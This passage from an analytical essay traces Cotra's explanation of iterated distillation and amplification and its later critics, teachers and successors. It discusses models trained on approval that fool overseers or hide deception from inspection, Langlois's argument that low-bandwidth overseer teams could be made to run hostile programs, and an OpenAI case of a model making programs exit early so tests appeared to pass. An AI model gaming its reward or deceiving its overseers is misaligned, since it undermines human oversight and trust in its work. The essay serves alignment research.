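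He feels "pretty safe" assuming that $10^8$ random questions would not contain an attack on a careful overseer, "pretty unsafe" with $10^{30}$, and unsure about the range in between. People could check the smaller number. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guesses that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a year's work by ten people would be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. Saunders treats the two figures as sizes for the set of allowed inputs, and gives rough equivalents:

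| Kind of input | $10^8$ possible inputs (probably safe) | $10^{30}$ possible inputs (probably unsafe) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

A short request for a meeting might fit within the safe limit, but the invitees' calendars would not. Saunders also points out that because the set of allowed inputs is finite, a lookup table of the human's response to each one could in principle replace the human. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do some task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

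Limiting how much each person sees means losing abilities that people have but can't explain. Someone who speaks French and English may not know how they translate a sentence, so they can't divide the work among people who each see two words of it. Christiano, who credits the example to Dai, accepts that the translation will get worse, and that after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French and recommend a dictionary. He hopes that it can learn to safely use outside sources of knowledge, including human translators.

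He also thinks some abilities can return in a different form. In a game he played three times, two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend this with claims about the lines around an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily, although three rounds are limited evidence. He also believes amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

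Saunders argues that with low-bandwidth oversight, people have to work out explicitly how to reason and the AI learns from that, rather than learning to reason from humans. This made him more nervous about the whole approach, and he warns against combining evidence for the two versions. A reader may find the high-bandwidth version plausible and then become more confident because Christiano thinks IDA could work, although Christiano has more faith in the low-bandwidth version. Readers of Cotra's post are especially likely to make this mistake. The small pieces also make corrigibility harder to teach, a problem that earned Dai $5,000 in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018).

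### Imitation and reward in distillation

Cotra wants developers to train A[1] with "narrow and safe techniques", but doesn't explain what would make them safe. Yudkowsky describes the difficulty in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* as the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is often easy to check that a system does X, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. For example, developers can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube and count its moves, but that test would not show whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

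A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its output would have all the same properties as that person's. This idea interests Yudkowsky more than anything else in Christiano's work, but he worries about how quickly the protection disappears once the imitation is imperfect. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent would still be fairly safe. But if all anyone knows is that a human can't tell the copy from a person, it might do any harm that a human can't detect. Cotra's example of imitation learning, in which the model learns to fool a second model, has the same weakness, because the result is only as good as the second model's ability to spot differences. Exact imitation may also be harder than superhuman performance. Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to build a Go program that beats the 19th-century master Shusaku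 than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would work but thinks it implausible, and he doesn't rely on it. He relies on two other things:

- Informed oversight means that a smarter overseer can see enough of the model's thinking to notice when it has chosen an action for the sake of a harmful side effect. A second model that shares weights with the first might produce explanations for the overseer.
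- Training for worst-case behaviour means that developers look for situations in which the model is especially likely to do harm, prove that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

Christiano says both problems are hard, but he sees no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. His proposal also assumes that amplification works. Cotra's assumption that distillation preserves alignment depends on solving both problems or finding a substitute.

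The risks developers have to guard against also depend on the training signal. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses imitation and approval as separate proposals. In the budget example, A[1] learns to reproduce the team's budget under imitation, while under approval it draws up its own for the team to score.

Given unlimited data, model size and training time, the imitation version approaches HCH ("Humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of people who consult one another. Whether the result is aligned depends on what those people do. The approval version generally approaches a tree in which people alternate with models, each of which maximises the approval of a person who consults an older model. Showing that this is safe would require understanding the behaviour of every such model, and any of them might have learned to game its score. Training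 on approval gives a model a direct incentive to fool H. It may also lead the model to hide facts or make its internals harder to read, which would weaken informed oversight.

Approval also has advantages. People usually find it easier to judge work than to produce it, so Hubinger expects that training might be more efficient, and the model could come up with ideas that no human would have had. But it could also come up with bad ideas that sound convincing. A client will notice if a budget fails within a week, but if the flaw takes ten years to appear, the model will look better than it is for all that time. The two versions converge if the score only measures how close the answer is to what the human would have done before seeing it, because being persuasive then doesn't raise the score.

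Christiano has called approval his preferred approach to distillation, which makes his need for the additional safeguards greater. Hubinger considers two ways to add them. The amplified system could periodically inspect the model for deception, but a model that had already become deceptive might hide it. Or developers could continuously train the model to pass the inspection, which might prevent deception from developing but might also produce a model that passes without being safe.

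### What the method is meant to achieve

Cotra's post doesn't mention HCH, the ideal that repeated amplification is meant to approximate. HCH is what the growing team in the earlier example would become if the rounds never ended. No computer could run it, but researchers can use it to ask what would happen if distillation were perfect. Hubinger notes that if some problem requires a sudden insight that no tree of people could reproduce, IDA by imitation won't solve it either.

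Christiano's aim is also more modest than Cotra's phrase "arbitrarily high capabilities" might suggest. According to Saunders, he only wants to build an aligned agent that is as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. He does not claim that it could solve every problem a human can, that it would never do something catastrophic or misunderstand its instructions, or that it could safely improve itself. The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent that matches a superhuman system is itself superhuman, but Christiano's standard only requires IDA to match other methods, whatever level of capability they reach.

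Keeping up with competitors also depends on the resources needed for training, which Cotra admits she hasn't explored. Hubinger's test is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its competitors could use the method without losing that lead. Human time is one obstacle. Yudkowsky understood from Christiano that each simulated person could work for only a day, because developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a month. Hubinger suggests that the model could stand in for H whenever it is confident. He thinks imitating human language could be efficient enough for general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. He also thinks training might stall if the model never passes the safety inspection. The 2018 experiments don't help much with these questions because they involved no people.

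Cotra acknowledges that IDA is a template with steps still to be specified, and that it covers only the learned parts of an AI system. Developers would have to make sure separately that other parts, such as search or logic, preserve alignment.

Some of the gaps matter less for the many people who later found the post in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts by Christiano and others that he began publishing in November 2018. He placed Cotra's post in the third part, which he calls the core. The first part includes *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which explains his narrower aim, and the second includes *Humans Consulting HCH* and *Corrigibility*, which comes directly before Cotra's post. Unlike the readers of March 2018, anyone who read the sequence in order had already come across these ideas. But none of the earlier posts is about low-bandwidth oversight, so even these readers would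 probably have imagined an executive with a staff of capable assistants.

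## How the post was used in criticism, teaching and later AI work

### The critics of spring 2018

On 8 March 2018, four days after Cotra's post appeared, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* he asked for links by 20 April, accepted already published work, and listed obstacles he thought might be fatal. One was that important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split up safely.

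Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. William Saunders won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano counted this as clarification rather than a new observation. The remaining $3,000 went to commenter Eric Langlois for an argument about low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano hoped that overseers who each see only a tiny input would be safe from harmful messages. Langlois replied that a team of such overseers can probably carry out any computation. It could, for example, keep the contents of a Turing machine's tape behind one reference and the position of the reading head behind another. An attacker could then submit an input that the team runs as a program, although no member sees anything harmful. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add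 code to a program makes it do something new by chaining together fragments it already contains. Saunders added that tiny inputs might also make such attacks harder for the team to notice.

Langlois made a second objection, which was more general and did not win anything: if the final model is aligned with H, it must contain H's values in some form, and so must every A[i] before it. In that case, developers might as well train a model on those values directly. A commenter pointed out that A[1] can't learn H's values with low-bandwidth oversight. It is supposed to learn corrigibility, and a much later model would learn values from its user. Langlois thought the argument still worked with "corrigibility" in place of "values", and Christiano agreed that if developers could train a fast corrigible model without a more powerful overseer, they could skip amplification. Langlois used Cotra's symbols,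 and Cotra's post makes this misunderstanding easy because it leaves out corrigibility.

Armstrong relied on the post most openly, writing in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that his understanding of the method was based "mainly on this post". Dai identified it in a comment as "Ajeya's article", and the assumptions Armstrong quotes are Cotra's. Yudkowsky wrote the summary in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* on 16 March and named two descriptions of the approach: "ALBA", an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". By the latter he presumably meant Cotra's post, which has that title and was then 12 days old. Saunders wrote that a text with the same title was sufficient background for *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He also described a post in which the overseer solves problems with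 machine-learned assistants, which fits Cotra's.

Yudkowsky had also talked to Christiano at length, but still warned that he might be criticising his own "potentially straw misunderstanding". Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, but not with his account of what Christiano believed at the time. Armstrong relied more on the summary. He thought IDA was meant to produce an aligned A[N] without solving the hard problems of human values. He said he would have written a very different critique if he had thought people saw it as a way to amplify human abilities moderately, perhaps up to A[10], and then use those abilities on the hard problems. Cotra's phrase about arbitrarily high capabilities leads readers towards his interpretation.

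The post seems to have made outside criticism easier. Someone who had been working with Ought for a few months called Armstrong's text "basically the first serious critique I've seen", and had found very little on the subject beyond Christiano's own writing and Ought's work. A participant in the prize discussion saw a danger that policymakers might want to deploy IDA before anyone had solved its less obvious problems, because it looks plausibly safe, especially with high-bandwidth oversight (the kind Cotra's post suggests).

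### Where the name came from

In October 2017 Christiano was calling the idea "iterated capability amplification", as in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In a later discussion, before he had published any experiments, someone complained that the idea still had no proper name, which made it seem like one man's personal project. Christiano replied that he probably preferred "iterated distillation and amplification" at the moment, and thought the name came from "some combination of Ajeya and Daniel Dewey". Dewey was Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Two people objected that the name was too general, because it also described AlphaGo Zero and did not identify what was new in Christiano's proposal.

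Christiano and colleagues used the shorter name "iterated amplification" in their October 2018 paper. Christiano gave his sequence the same title that November, and LessWrong's topic page also uses it. Hubinger prefers "imitative amplification" for the version that distils by imitation. But IDA, the abbreviation of Cotra's title, remained in use, sometimes alongside the shorter name. Chi Nguyen (2020) writes in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that "IDA stands for Iterated Amplification". When a reader asked what had happened to the D, Nguyen explained that many people called the agenda IDA even though Christiano's sequence had the other name. Another reader was glad to see distillation in the acronym, because explicitly splitting up every task had sounded too slow to compete with other AI systems. Distillation addresses that worry because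 the trained model no longer has to split up the tasks.

### What teachers kept and changed

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu recommends Cotra's summary as an introduction and later corrects what he calls a common misconception. The misconception is that the agenda consists entirely of running an aligned assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating this, "much like how AlphaGo Zero improves its policy network". Cotra's post describes something close to this. Zhu says it captures how capability grows but omits the parts meant to ensure alignment. In his account, imitation mainly gets a new model started. Most of the assurance comes from training the model by reinforcement learning to answer questions about its own reasoning, while the amplified overseer runs thorough audits at random and penalises anything subversive. Christiano had no major disagreements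 with the FAQ.

Nguyen had no background in machine learning and spent about four weeks on the agenda during a summer fellowship in 2019. The resulting guide describes Cotra's post and a video by Robert Miles, who makes popular explanations of AI safety, as easy to understand but limited in scope and short on detail. Christiano's own sequence, by contrast, could be quite difficult. Nguyen's guide sets out the loop as simple arithmetic. A system starts with ability $X$, amplification adds $a$, and distillation takes away $d$, which leaves

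$$X + a - d$$

A round is worth running only if $a > d$, meaning that amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. This condition makes the trade-off easy to see, but it measures ability and not alignment, so a model could meet it in every round while becoming less trustworthy.

Christiano reviewed the first third to half of Nguyen's guide, and his comments remain in the text. Nguyen had presented IDA as a safe version of self-play, the kind of training AlphaGo Zero used. Christiano wrote that IDA had no particular connection with self-play, and that he wanted to compete with deep learning more broadly. Nguyen had also imagined a system that keeps improving itself for anywhere from seconds to millennia. Christiano answered that the iteration happens in parallel with ordinary training and takes exactly as long. Someone who knew IDA from Cotra's story of successive assistants and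 the comparison with AlphaGo Zero could easily have both misunderstandings, although Nguyen had read other sources too.

*AGISF Week 4*, a session from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, presents IDA as one way for people to keep giving good feedback when a task becomes too hard for them to evaluate. Cotra instead asks how developers could make a safe imitator more capable. The loop is the same in both, but the session presents it as a way to produce a better training signal.

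The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French organisation CeSIA, also teaches IDA as a source of training signals. It drops the Go comparison and starts with a language model that helps diagnose illnesses. One copy gathers the symptoms, another matches them with known conditions, and a third suggests tests. The model combines their work into a report, which medical experts review. Developers then retrain the model on the outputs and the experts' feedback. Cotra's H hands out the subtasks and combines the answers, whereas these experts only see the finished report, so the example is closer to training on approval than to the imitation Cotra describes.

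The textbook also presents Cotra's three assumptions as the first three of seven "limitations and criticisms". This could mislead a student, because Cotra's argument for the method fails if the method doesn't preserve alignment, which is more serious than a limitation. The textbook's version of the assumption about people is weaker too. Cotra assumes that some humans can reach arbitrarily high capabilities through amplification, while the textbook assumes only that they can use assistants to "solve complex problems effectively".

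The textbook restores some of what Cotra left out, including security amplification and reliability amplification. Reliability amplification means combining several copies of a model so that together they fail less often than any one copy. If a model goes wrong 1% of the time and a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, the task fails with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The textbook suggests putting each question to three copies and taking a majority vote. If their errors were independent, two or more copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, but copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes.

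*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the research field, follows Cotra's post more closely. It reprints the pseudocode with credit to her and keeps the comparison of the human to a team leader who delegates parts of a task. However, its version of the Go comparison describes self-play as the amplification step and training on the games as distillation. In Cotra's version, the amplifier is the search that improves each move, which gives the network something better than its own choices to imitate. The survey's version leaves out that explanation.

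The survey also draws on a 2022 retelling by Mukobi, a student, which applies IDA to Gato, a DeepMind model that learned many tasks from specialised AI systems. The survey treats Gato as confirmation that current deep learning can carry out the distillation step, and as a hint of amplification, since Gato's range of skills might help it learn new tasks faster. According to the survey, Gato has no safe method for either step. The case for distillation seems fair, but Gato's training data didn't come from a human working with copies of Gato, so there was no loop between amplification and distillation.

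| Retelling | Go comparison | Conditions for success | Who does the amplifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen | Widened to self-play in general | Each round gains more than it loses | AIs that can put questions to other AIs |
| AI Safety Atlas | Dropped | Cotra's three, listed as limitations | Copies of a model, with experts as reviewers |
| *AI Alignment* | Kept, with self-play in place of search | Errors do not keep accumulating | A human who delegates to the model |

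All three keep the loop, but the human's role varies the most. Careless retelling is not the only reason, since Christiano himself wrote in late 2018 that the human "isn't really an essential part" and thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. Cotra's argument by induction would then need a different starting point, because it begins with an aligned H.

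### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related loop in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They train each agent on a learned model of what users approve of, and the previous agent helps users judge the new agent's work. If the new agent writes fantasy novels, for instance, helpers could summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the flow of the prose, so that users can decide how good the novel is without reading all of it.

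The agenda describes this as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation, and cites the October 2018 paper. Like Cotra's post, it argues by induction, on the condition that errors do not build up from one agent to the next. There is less evidence of influence. One of the method's developers named Cotra's post and the October paper as the clearest accounts of Christiano's idea, but said that the team had understood amplification quite differently when it developed its own method. As Christiano understood it, the team had arrived at the method mostly independently.

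The later survey uses Cotra's range of training methods to point out that reward modelling does not necessarily distil a narrow model. In the DeepMind proposal, users judge outcomes, so the agent has more freedom than Cotra's imitator to find its own way to a good rating.

### IDA as a way to raise capability

By 2025 some writers were using the name IDA mainly for a method of making models more capable. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, IDA is one of the advances behind Agent-3, a model that the fictional company OpenBrain builds in March 2027. OpenBrain amplifies a model by letting it think for longer or by running many copies that consult one another. It then trains a new model to reach the same results with less computation. The scenario keeps the loop and the Go comparison, citing AlphaGo as a precedent, but no human directs the copies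 and nothing in the loop is there to preserve alignment.

Deep Cogito, an American start-up, used the name IDA for real models in the same month. It released five, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and described IDA as its strategy for aligning superintelligence. It said that amplification uses extra computation to reach better answers, and distillation trains the improvement back into the model. The company reported that its models beat open models of similar size on standard tests. It released larger models in July 2025 and reported that their chains of reasoning were about 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If a model needs fewer steps to reach equally good answers, distillation has probably worked. But these results measure capability, and give little evidence about whether the models try to do what people want.

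### Where present-day training falls on Cotra's range

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how far a leading approach to training had moved from the narrow end. The company began with a model trained to predict text, most of it written by people. This is imitation, but of a vast number of writers rather than one trusted expert. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, developers then rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format, without showing the model any examples of how to reason. Its score on a mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

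The second stage is broad because the model finds its own way to the answer. Unlike Cotra's broad reinforcement learning, it rewards the model without waiting to see the eventual consequences in the world. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, rewarding correct answers captures nearly the whole goal, as rewarding wins does in Go. In programming, the reward usually depends on passing a set of tests, which is only a proxy for the goal. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. This is a small-scale example of the kind of failure Cotra expected from broad training.

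For the final R1 model, DeepSeek also collected successful answers from a model trained in this way and used them as examples in a further round of training. This resembles amplification followed by distillation, but the examples were selected for correctness, so the process is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to a person working with a team of assistants.

Similar training loops can arise independently of Cotra's post. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites Anthony, Tian and Barber's 2017 paper on expert iteration, which predates the post. Christiano wrote in 2018 that training would quite likely take this form "even if people never read anything I write".
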